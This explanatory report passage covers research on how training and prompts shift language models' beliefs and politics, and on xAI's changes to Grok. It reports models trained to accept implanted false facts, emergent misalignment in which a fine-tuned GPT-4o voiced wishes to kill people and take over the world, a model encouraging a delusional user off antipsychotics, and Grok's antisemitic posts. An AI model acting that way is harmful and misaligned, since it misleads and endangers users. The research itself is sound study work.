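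It is much easier to argue a chatbot out of a false claim that comes from its system prompt than one that comes from training. In the same experiments, a model with a persuasive system prompt would use a false claim in its work, then often abandon it in a debate. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make claims in a prompt hold up as well as trained ones by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to accept any claim inside a special tag. After training on 10,000 false facts, the model went along with new ones in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9%, without mentioning the tag. It still abandoned false claims under pushback more often than models that had learned a single false fact from documents.

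A developer might also teach a model a false claim by accident. The forum post *Negation neglect* describes models that learn that a claim is true from text that labels it false. If that happens with political claims, training a model on fact-checks of partisan myths could teach it the myths.

Implanting a false fact can harm a model in other ways, but the evidence is mixed. Sutradhar and Roger found that learning one false fact from documents made a model worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used a simple classifier to score the truth of statements from 0 to 1, based on the activations of Llama-3 8B. Before training, plainly true statements scored 0.88 higher than plainly false ones. After training on a single false fact, the gap shrank to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the fact. Training on neutral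 dialogues left the gap unchanged, but training on maths problems shrank it to 0.75, so the cause may be unfamiliar text as much as falsehood.

None of the models that Sutradhar and Roger tested got measurably worse on three standard capability tests, including GSM8K. Training on false data therefore doesn't always cause a drop like the 16-point one that followed the false food-safety training. The food-safety data rejected scientific thinking in general, whereas an implanted fact changes one belief. A model that has absorbed a few partisan falsehoods may do maths as well as before, so a good GSM8K score can't show that ideological training avoided teaching it falsehoods.

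### Errors that nobody put in

The argument by premises is about what a developer has to put into the training data. It doesn't guarantee what the model will write afterwards, and some of the worst outputs in the experiment by Graham and colleagues had no counterpart in that data.

The researchers rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in a conversational tone and trained another model on them. When they asked it about political scientist Charles Murray's research, it generated the claim that genetic differences account for about 70–80% of the gap between Black and white IQ scores. The researchers class such claims as pseudoscience, and they had excluded race and other culture-war topics from the training answers. The left-leaning economics model produced the claim that nonviolent movements often achieve only symbolic gains, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had prompted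 it to make the best case for violent revolution.

The clearest factual error came from a model that Graham and colleagues trained on 100 short answers about musical taste, which favored country over hip-hop and had no political content. When asked about Jewish people, the model claimed that they make up 40% of Congress. The real share is about 6%. The model scored 95.5% on the math benchmark GSM8K, slightly better than before this training.

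A likely explanation is association, as in the experiment with Trump's style. People who praise country music or free markets also tend to express certain other opinions, and some of them make certain false claims, so training a model on that praise makes those opinions and claims more likely too. Graham and colleagues say on a conference poster that they don't really know the mechanism, but that the models seem to adopt specific personas based on the details of the data.

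Association with the right can't fully explain this, though, because balanced economics answers made the model just as extreme on the right-wing prompts (0.28) as right-leaning ones did. The academic tone may have taught the model to discuss any claim, however offensive, with detachment, or the fine-tuning may have undone some of GPT-4.1's earlier safety training. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma-3, a smaller open model from Google, the overall effect was weaker, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left, but the balanced answers moved the model 0.06 to the right, further than the right-leaning answers did.

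Training on narrowly bad data can have even broader effects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and the model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and found that the model also scored 19.5 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The model became less accurate about the world even though the code it was trained on contained no false statements about it.

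Schreiber and Goldstein tried 12 open models and saw the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It tended to appear late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write the flawed code. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should study how models generalise from training data instead of describing them as if they had human personalities. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that part of the effect may be "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training erases the results of earlier training.

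Graham and colleagues think forgetting can't explain their results, because left-leaning data moved models left and right-leaning data moved them right. This is a good reason to think association explains the political lean. Forgetting could still explain some of the extremity, since balanced data also made models more extreme.

The distinction between forgetting and association matters to a developer who wants the ideology without the errors, because mixing in ordinary training data should reduce forgetting more than association. Graham and colleagues added one generic example for each economics example. The average shift to the right fell from 0.20 to 0.02, but the shift to the left fell only to 0.10, and extreme left-wing outputs hardly changed. The researchers suggest that adding generic examples works better against right-leaning training because GPT-4.1 already leans left.

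Early stopping looks less promising for ideology than for flawed code. On Gemma-3, half the usual amount of training produced most of the shift in both directions. The researchers didn't try much shorter runs, so there may be an earlier point when the model has learned the economics and little else.

A developer who only wants a market-friendly economics tutor may do better to put examples in the prompt than to fine-tune. Five right-leaning answers in GPT-4.1's system prompt moved its economics answers by 0.21, compared with 0.26 for fine-tuning, and had almost no effect on most other topics. Left-leaning examples did shift answers on other topics, though generally less than fine-tuning did.

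### True sentences, false picture

A simple calculation shows how far selective emphasis can mislead people. Suppose ten equally strong, independent studies have examined a claim, and three support it while seven count against it. Each has a likelihood ratio of 2. This means that a supporting result is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and a contrary result is twice as likely if the claim is false. To combine the studies, start with the odds before seeing any evidence, double them for each supporting study and halve them for each contrary one. Starting from even odds (1 to 1):

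- **All ten studies:** 2³ ÷ 2⁷ = 1/16, so the odds are 1 to 16 and the probability is 1/17, or about 6%.
- **Only the three supporting studies:** 2³ = 8, so the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability is 8/9, or about 89%.
- **Only the seven contrary studies:** 1 ÷ 2⁷ = 1/128, so the odds are 1 to 128 and the probability is 1/129, or about 0.8%.

If a model accurately describes the three supporting studies and leaves out the rest, every sentence is true. But a reader who takes those three for all the evidence will be 89% confident in a claim that warrants only 6% confidence. A model that cites only the seven contrary studies is just as selective, but its reader ends up much closer to 6%. One-sidedness does more harm when it favors the side with the weaker evidence, whichever side that is.

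The harm also depends on the reader not knowing about the selection. Someone who knows there are ten studies, and that the model mentions every one in favour, can work out that the other seven are against and get back to 6%.

Premise 3 is therefore true but easy to misuse, because a developer can train a model to mislead using only true statements. But the ideology doesn't require misleading anyone. A model could lead with the three studies, explain why they matter to people who hold the view, and add that most of the evidence goes against it.

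The supplement-marketing model in the table is a rough test of how training on selective emphasis affects a model. Graham and colleagues trained it on 50 sales answers in which every claim had research support and every dose was within the range studied, but the choice of claims always favoured the product. Its pushback on delusions fell to 0.59, and it supported a user with grandiose delusions who had stopped taking antipsychotics. The sales habit also carried over, with the model inviting the user to join a "housing reading group" after a long attack on landlords.

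The answers' pushy, confident tone may have caused some of this, in addition to the selection of claims. Pushback fell by almost the same amount after the accurate food-safety answers in a "wellness" tone, which differed from the plain version mainly in style. A cleaner experiment would keep the tone neutral and change only which studies the answers mention.

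## Does training for accuracy favour one political side?

A developer who wants to avoid ideology could try training a model only to be accurate. Many people on the left would expect that model to agree with them, and could quote a famous joke by Stephen Colbert, a satirist who played a conservative pundit on television. He told it at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner in April 2006. According to CAUSEweb's *Quote*, an entry on a website for statistics teachers, Colbert dismissed the president's 32% approval rating on the grounds that polls only reflect what people think in reality, and "reality has a well-known liberal bias".

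Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, makes a serious case that AI companies push models left by training them to be harmless and honest. Harmlessness fits progressive ethics, which centre on preventing harm and treating people fairly. An honest model also contradicts people who deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, and such people are more common on the far right.

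The part of the argument about harm concerns values rather than accuracy. Hagendorff accepts that conservatives also value authority, loyalty and sanctity, which the companies' guidelines leave out. A developer could add those values and get a different political lean without changing any of the model's factual claims. Only the part about honesty supports Colbert's line, and Hagendorff's examples of dishonesty all come from the right.

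Chatbots tend to lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026), for instance, found a left lean in seven of eight models. This finding doesn't establish whether training for accuracy is the reason.

### Training on facts alone

Fulay and colleagues tested this directly. They took three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, and turned them into reward models that score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, one at a time:

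- **TruthfulQA**, the misconceptions test, includes questions such as what happens if you say "Bloody Mary" three times in front of a mirror.
- **FEVER** contains claims drawn from Wikipedia, such as that Usain Bolt is a sprinter.
- **SciQ** covers science, such as what the ozone layer protects the Earth from.
- **A generated set** contains 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote, such as that orangutans are great apes.

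The researchers trained reward models of three sizes on each of four datasets, which made 12 cases, and ran each case five times. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic for each pair, similar in style and length. In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

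The training data might have contained political material, so the researchers searched it for political keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets was political, including a SciQ question about the main cause of recent global warming. The researchers removed this material before training, but the political lean still appeared.

The political lean might also come from wording. If false statements and right-leaning statements both use "not" more often, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing that word. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that uses only runs of up to three words. It showed the same lean when trained on the generated facts, so wording may well explain that result. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relation to the reward models' scores.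 They did not determine the cause.

### Why a higher score doesn't mean a truer statement

In many of the pairs, the two statements differ in values. In one, the left-leaning statement is that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning one is that employers should decide. Evidence about family leave is relevant, but it can't make either statement true. Other pairs mix values with facts. In the pair about universal basic income, the left-leaning statement is that it is necessary to address inequality, and the right-leaning one is that it discourages work, which researchers can test.

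Nobody checked which statement in each pair was more accurate. A reward model trained on facts about subjects such as orangutans and the ozone layer has to score a statement about family leave by its resemblance to those facts. Some of the right-leaning statements are also poor versions of conservative views. For example, the left-leaning statement on public transport is that the service should be accessible and affordable, while the right-leaning one is that people should rely on private vehicles. A reward model could score the first higher because it sounds more reasonable.

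The results by topic are evidence against the idea that the reward models were recognising truth. Fulay and colleagues fitted a regression with one term for the overall lean and another for each topic, which together give the average gap on a topic. The truth-trained models scored left-leaning statements about 0.23 points higher on labour unions but only 0.07 higher on climate change. They scored right-leaning statements 0.03 higher on taxation and 0.15 higher on the death penalty.

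If these models had learned to distinguish truth from falsehood, the gap should have been largest on climate change, where one side often denies well-established facts. But the gap on unions was more than three times as large, though arguments about unions are mostly about values and open empirical questions. No known fact makes the case for the death penalty truer than the case against it, either. The gaps are also small. Under the formula for raters' choices, even a gap of 0.23 means choosing the left-leaning statement only about 56% of the time.

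Later work has supported the finding about size. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models with German political parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that matches voters to parties. Larger models were closer to the left-leaning parties. But this questionnaire too measures opinions, so it can't show that larger models lean left because they know more.

### Political questions that have answers

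Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* by asking about research findings. They started with 10,490 results from leading economics and finance journals. Each result consists of a cause, an outcome and the direction of the effect, called its sign. For example, a result might be that a rise in the minimum wage reduced employment in a particular place and period.

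To find the politically contested results, the researchers asked four language models (versions of GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok) to predict which sign a supporter of government intervention would expect for each result and which sign a supporter of free markets would expect. The models didn't see the actual results. The researchers took a majority vote on each prediction and called a result contested if the two votes differed. That left 1,056 results, or about 10%. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications. One accepted 94% of them and the other 98%, though they were approving labels rather than writing their own.

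The published finding matched the pro-government expectation in 507 of the contested cases, the pro-market one in 371, and neither in the rest. The researchers then gave 20 models a description of the setting and asked whether the effect was positive, negative, absent or mixed. Seventeen models were more accurate when the finding matched the pro-government expectation.

| Models | Accuracy, pro-government findings | Accuracy, pro-market findings | Gap (points) | Lean of errors |
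|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed models (average) | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| 7 open models (average) | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |
| Grok 3-mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +16.6 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4-1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |

The last column takes the number of wrong answers that matched the pro-government expectation, subtracts the number that matched the pro-market one, and divides by all the model's errors. A positive number means that the model's mistakes lean towards government. (Some gaps differ from the accuracy columns by 0.1 because of rounding.)

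These results matter because the direction of each finding, positive or negative, doesn't depend on anyone's politics. If models favoured pro-government answers only because the evidence does, they should do just as well when the evidence favours markets. Most did worse, so someone who asks about a pro-market finding is more likely to get a wrong answer. The average gap was 20 points in healthcare but only one in trade.

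The gap doesn't seem to come from harder questions. When the researchers matched the two groups by subject and difficulty, the gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.5, though the difficulty ratings came from a language model. The gap also remained when the researchers reworded the prompt in five ways.

Most of the gap could still have an innocent explanation. Of the 878 findings that matched one side, 57.7% matched the pro-government side. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing the pro-government sign 57.7% of the time. If we ignore "absent" and "mixed" answers, its accuracy will be:

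- **On pro-government findings:** 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.577 = 70.4%
- **On pro-market findings:** 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.423 = 59.6%

The real averages across the 20 models were 70.3% and 59.8%. A guesser with no political leaning who knew only what economists usually find would show almost the same gap. Matching the questions by difficulty doesn't rule out this explanation, because the model would still answer the matched questions based on what economists usually find.

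The direction of the errors is a better test. The imaginary guesser makes about 150 errors in each direction, so its errors have no lean. The real errors leaned towards government by 7.3% in the open models and 2.3% in the closed ones. Some of the lean is therefore error that the published evidence doesn't explain, though only a small amount in the closed models. Several of the more recent models tested made errors that leaned towards markets instead.

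Lee and colleagues add that journals may not publish a representative sample of true effects. If editors prefer findings that support intervention, the 57.7% figure is slanted, and a model that learned it would reproduce the slant.

If Colbert's line held for AI, more accurate models would favour the left more. In this test, the three models with the highest accuracy on contested findings (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4-1 Fast) had some of the smallest gaps. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that made no mistakes would have no gap.

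### Where a lean could come from

The text that models learn from is one likely source. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models and used two other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pretraining collections, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The ratio was higher in the later training sets of one model, OLMo 3, at 4.5 to one in its preference data and 6.3 to one in its example dialogues. Only about 2.5% of the documents in those later sets leaned either way.

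The models' positions on eight issues, such as migration and welfare, also matched those in their training data (average correlation 0.88). The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the data caused the positions. The pretraining collections are also so similar to each other (average correlation 0.96) that a model would probably match one it wasn't trained on almost as well.

Human raters are another possible source of the lean. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a reward model picks up any systematic tilt in their preferences. Fulay and colleagues also tested three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three leaned left. The overall term in the regression was about ten times as large for them as for the truth-trained models (0.52 against 0.05). The two groups differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that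 raters' preferences contribute more to the lean than training on facts does.

Hagendorff writes that the lean seems to come from this later training, not simply from internet text. Newer evidence suggests that both stages contribute. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 already had the same positions as the finished version, only weaker. In the economics test, the base versions of two Qwen models had gaps of 9.9 and 11.5 points in favour of pro-government findings, which grew to 20.3 and 16.4 points after the models were trained to follow instructions.

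A political lean can also spread through correlations between topics, as it probably did in the model trained on musical taste. If the people who write textbooks mostly support unions, a reward model that learns to prefer textbook statements could score pro-union statements higher without learning any facts about unions. This would explain why the gap was larger on unions than on climate change, but it doesn't easily explain the rightward results on taxation and the death penalty. Careful factual text also doesn't always push a model left. The balanced economics answers that Graham and colleagues wrote moved Gemma-3 slightly to the right.

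### Experts against the left and against the right

On contested subjects, training a model to be accurate mostly means training it to agree with experts, so expert consensus is a further source of political lean. Economists are a useful example because they are often polled about policy. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez (2021) surveyed about 1,400 members of the American Economic Association for *Consensus among economists 2020*. The Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* reports a poll of prominent US economists on President Biden's proposal to stop large landlords raising rents by more than 5% a year. The New Zealand Initiative's *Finding consensus* reports results from a think tank's panel of New Zealand economists.

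| Claim | Economists' answers | Whose position it counts against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general economic welfare | 95% agree (69% without a proviso) | Protectionists, now mainly the US right | Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez |
| Immigration generally has a net positive effect on the US economy | 97% agree (78%) | Right | Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez |
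| Climate change poses a major risk to the US economy | 86% agree (72%) | Right | Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez |
| Universal health insurance would raise economic welfare in the US | 88% agree (69%) | Right | Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez |
| Biden's rent cap would make middle-income Americans substantially better off | 2% agree, 74% disagree | Left | Clark Center |
| Biden's rent cap would substantially reduce the supply of apartments to rent | 72% agree, 7% disagree | Left | Clark Center |
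| Rent controls have not improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing | 82% agree | Left | New Zealand Initiative |

The first four results look a little stronger than they are, because people in that survey could qualify their agreement but not their disagreement. The Clark Center weights its answers by each economist's confidence.

The results of a single poll can contradict both sides. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that economists on the same US panel rejected an idea from each main candidate in the 2024 presidential election: Donald Trump's suggestion that presidents should have more say over monetary policy, and Kamala Harris's theory that price gouging had driven inflation.

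The table has more rows against the right than against the left, but the difference can't show which side is wrong more often. The totals depend on which questions the pollsters chose to ask, and there is no complete list of political claims to sample from. Counts of how often Grok flags each party's posts as false have a similar weakness.

The political side that agrees with an accurate answer can also change while the answer stays the same. In both the 1990 survey and the latest one, 95% of the economists surveyed agreed that tariffs and quotas usually reduce welfare. The Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy* describes similar results from a decade of the center's own polls. A model trained to repeat this view would have sounded like a Republican in 1990, but many Republicans would object to it now.

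Consensus can also change. The share of economists who agreed that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers fell from 82% in 1990 to 65% in the latest survey. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez suspect that new research explains the biggest shifts in their survey, though they haven't tested this. The economics blog Marginal Revolution gave its post on the survey a political headline, *The new consensus of economists is further to the left* (2022).

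In the survey, 47% of the economists who gave their politics called themselves liberal or very liberal and only 11% conservative or very conservative, which makes the political reading harder to dismiss. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said*, found clear evidence of ideological bias in how economists judge statements, although 82% of their participants said that people should judge a statement only by its content. This doesn't make economists wrong about tariffs or rent control, and the poll suggests that conservative and liberal economists mostly reach the same conclusion from the evidence on rent control. But the bias is a reason to trust a consensus more when it goes against the politics of the people who hold it.

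The survey also includes value judgements. For example, 86% of the economists agreed that income in the US should be distributed more equally. Economists can estimate what a redistributive policy would cost, but their training doesn't make them authorities on how much equality is fair. A developer who trained a model on every statement that economists endorse might call this training for accuracy, but would be training the model on their values as well as their knowledge.

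### Separating accuracy from lean

Fulay and colleagues controlled how their models were trained, but they had no right answers to check their political statements against. Lee and colleagues did, but they mostly tested finished models, so they couldn't tell which part of the training had caused the errors. A study that controlled the training and used questions with right answers could show whether training for accuracy itself produces a political lean.

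The researchers would train some copies of one base model on nonpolitical facts and other copies on falsehoods in the same tone and on the same subjects. If both groups moved left, the cause would have to be the tone or the subjects, because the second group learned nothing true.

Every copy would then need two tests. The factual test should contain questions whose answers left-wing and right-wing experts have accepted in advance, with half the answers matching each side's expectations. The researchers should tell the models about the even split, so that a model has no reason to guess from what journals usually publish. They should also reverse the wording of some questions, as Bianchi and colleagues did. The other test would cover value judgements and record which side the model takes without scoring accuracy.

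If training on facts improved a model's accuracy equally on facts that favour the left and facts that favour the right, and left its values unchanged, the training would favour neither side. If accuracy improved equally but the model's values moved left, the lean would be a by-product, and a developer could try to remove it without making the model less accurate. But if the model improved less on facts that favour one side, it would be learning some of the other side's mistakes along with the truth.

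## What happened when xAI tried to change Grok's politics?

xAI's changes to Grok are much messier than a controlled experiment, but they are the largest public attempt to move a model's politics. Musk complained openly about particular answers, xAI published many of its system prompts, and journalists and researchers measured the results.

Musk's stated goals are "political neutrality" and a chatbot that is "maximally truth-seeking", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. xAI launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots that Musk considered left-leaning. When Grok also gave left-leaning answers, Musk blamed the amount of "woke" text on the web. The training data that Ceron and colleagues sampled suggests he was right that the text leans left, but that doesn't show that the resulting answers are false.

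### Six months of prompt changes

In February 2025, Grok users discovered an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that an xAI engineer blamed a recent hire from OpenAI and said the company had removed the instruction. In May, Grok started mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, and promised to publish its prompts from then on.

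A dispute about political violence led to the biggest changes. In June, a user on X, Musk's social network, objected to Grok's answer that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". The Decoder notes that multiple studies support this answer. Musk nevertheless accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

Days later, Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok on. Czopek found that the replies included many falsehoods, such as claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

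xAI introduced the next prompt over the July 4 weekend. The version from two months earlier had warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream media. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the new one went further and told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were substantiated. Soon afterwards, Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

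On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X. It suggested that people with Jewish surnames repeatedly appeared in "anti-white" activism, named Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with the problem, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took the chatbot offline, deleted posts and removed the "politically incorrect" instruction.

Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This may be part of the explanation, because some of the worst posts answered leading questions. But the new instructions probably contributed too. They didn't ask for antisemitism, and they required Grok to substantiate its claims, so this looks like another case of a model producing errors that nobody had asked for. Training may also have played a part. Alex Mahadevan, a specialist in AI and journalism at the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok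 partly on posts from X, where misinformation is common.

On July 9, xAI released Grok 4, which it had planned before the antisemitic posts. Two days later it told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. On July 15 it restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

### The New York Times test

The New York Times measured the effect of these prompts with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters used Grok's API, which lets developers send text directly to the model. They tested xAI's old system prompts one at a time, placing each before the questions, to recreate how Grok would have answered on different dates.

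By the July 11 prompt, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. Its answers on social topics such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left, with some exceptions. For example, its answer to how many genders there are changed from "potentially infinite" on July 8 to only two by July 11.

Grok's answers about political violence show how easily a prompt can change a factual answer. The Times asked which side had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to choose "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it answered that data and analysis linked the left to more violent incidents. That claim doesn't contradict the earlier one about deaths, because one side could commit more incidents while the other kills more people. But a count of incidents depends heavily on whether it includes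 things like vandalism. If a model switches from deaths to incidents because its owner disliked the first answer, the choice of measure is political, even if both figures are accurate.

The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that most of the rightward movement came from the prompt, and that the underlying model still had no strong right-wing default after a year and a half of complaints about "woke" training data.

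The test can't show how many of the new answers were worse, because it measured political lean rather than accuracy.

### The current model

Evidence about later versions of Grok is patchier. In November 2025, PJ Media (2025), a conservative outlet, complained that Grok still recommended voting Democrat when given sample ballots, but this was based on one writer's experience with one set of prompts.

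Grok 4.3 seems to tailor its answers about abortion to the user less than Grok 3 did, at least between strongly and moderately liberal users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used simulated users with different political identities to collect answers from Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3's average stance score was 9.24 for strongly liberal users and 5.05 for moderately liberal ones, while Grok 4.3 averaged 4.41 and 5.05. Both models answered these liberal users less than a third of the time, and each average comes from only 22 to 44 answers.

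A larger test in October 2026 found that Grok 4.7 strongly favored Republican candidates. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked the model whom to vote for in 479 US election races, telling it to name one candidate and not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that Convovo asked about each race three times, for 1,437 answers in all. Grok refused in 375 of them and chose a major-party candidate in 1,038. Of those choices, 952 (about 92%) were Republicans. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol favored Democrats almost as strongly.

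Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), so it wasn't just picking the likely local winner.

The preference depended a lot on what Grok found online. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, posts or pages from X in 41%, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. That version changed two things at once, so it can't prove that searching caused the preference. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also noticed instructions hidden from users in some Grok requests. The preference could come from the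 model, the sources it retrieves, the hidden instructions or some combination.

These figures are for the API. The Grok and ChatGPT consumer apps both refused to answer the same question, so most users would never have received the recommendations. However, a company that built a voting guide on the API might have passed them on to its customers.

### Grok as a fact-checker

People also use Grok for questions that have right answers. A user can write "@grok is this true?" under a post on X and usually get a public reply within about a minute. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar bot there.

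Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots between February and September 2025, which made up 7.6% of all interactions with them. A September 2026 revision with two more authors put the total at 1,555,275.

The researchers compared a sample of the bots' ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. In the first version, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The checkers agreed with each other significantly more often, 64.0% of the time. The revision used 188 posts and three hired checkers. In that version, Grok 3 agreed with the checkers 57.9% of the time, and the checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time (Wack and Warren 2026, *Fact-check?*).

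If two professional fact-checkers agree with each other only 59.3% of the time, then Grok, which matches one of them 57.9% of the time, agrees with a professional about as often as another professional does. Such low agreement is a reason to doubt both Grok's verdict on any one post and a single fact-checker's.

The improvement between versions may partly reflect which Grok the researchers used. In the first version, Grok did better through the API than as the public bot, and its agreement with the checkers through the API wasn't significantly lower than their agreement with each other. So the revised figure doesn't prove that the bot on X was as reliable as a professional.

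People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, which matches earlier results from professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people.

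Grok agreed with fact-checkers about which side's posts were less accurate, even though its owner wanted it to stop "parroting legacy media." But the posts that people question aren't a random sample. If users questioned only the most outrageous Republican posts and a more ordinary mix of Democratic ones, Republican posts would get more "false" ratings even if the two parties were equally accurate overall. The results also combine months before and after the July prompts, so they could obscure a change in Grok's ratings. Comparing its June and August verdicts on similar posts would be a much better test of whether the prompts changed them.

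Wack and Warren studied a later period, using a 10% random sample of certain common fact-checking requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. The share was 52.0% for posts about politics and government, so Grok wasn't debunking everything or agreeing with everyone.

As a check, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same posts. When it reached a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" ratings and 79.8% of Grok's "false" ratings. This suggests that by early 2026 xAI had not turned Grok into an outlier on most factual claims. However, the two models may rely on similar web pages and could make the same mistakes. Wack and Warren don't report verdicts by party.

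Only 30.4% of Grok's answers in this sample named a source or gave a link. Most referred vaguely to reports or searches. A reader who suspects that xAI has adjusted Grok's politics therefore often can't easily check where a verdict came from.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading the bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Participants' responses divided along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

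### Grokipedia

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and promised that Grokipedia would aim for "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". xAI can change a system prompt overnight, but an encyclopedia gives researchers a fixed text to compare with an alternative such as Wikipedia.

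For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 883,858 articles, almost the whole site, within days of the launch. About 56% carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these were very similar to the originals. The rest differed more, though some still contained passages copied word for word.

Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but they were less reliable on average. The first four rows below use ratings by Wikipedia's editors, and the last uses outside reliability scores, which run from 0 to 1.

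| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sources scoring 0.6 or more | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's list is a bit unfair, since Musk's complaint is that Wikipedia's editors trust the wrong sources. The outside scores, which help with this problem, show a smaller gap in the same direction. The fourth row also exaggerates the difference, because an article with more citations has more chances to include a bad one.

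Grokipedia cited some sources that are hard to defend by any standard, including the neo-Nazi website Stormfront (42 citations) and the conspiracy site InfoWars (34). Wikipedia cited neither. These citations are a tiny share of Grokipedia's total, and it also relied more on academic and government sources. The number of bad citations also doesn't measure how many of its statements are false, because an article can cite a bad source for a true claim.

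In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared the political slant of the two sites' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians. They split each biography into sentences and used a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to estimate the probability that each sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. They calculated a biography's lean as the average of the first probability minus the average of the second.

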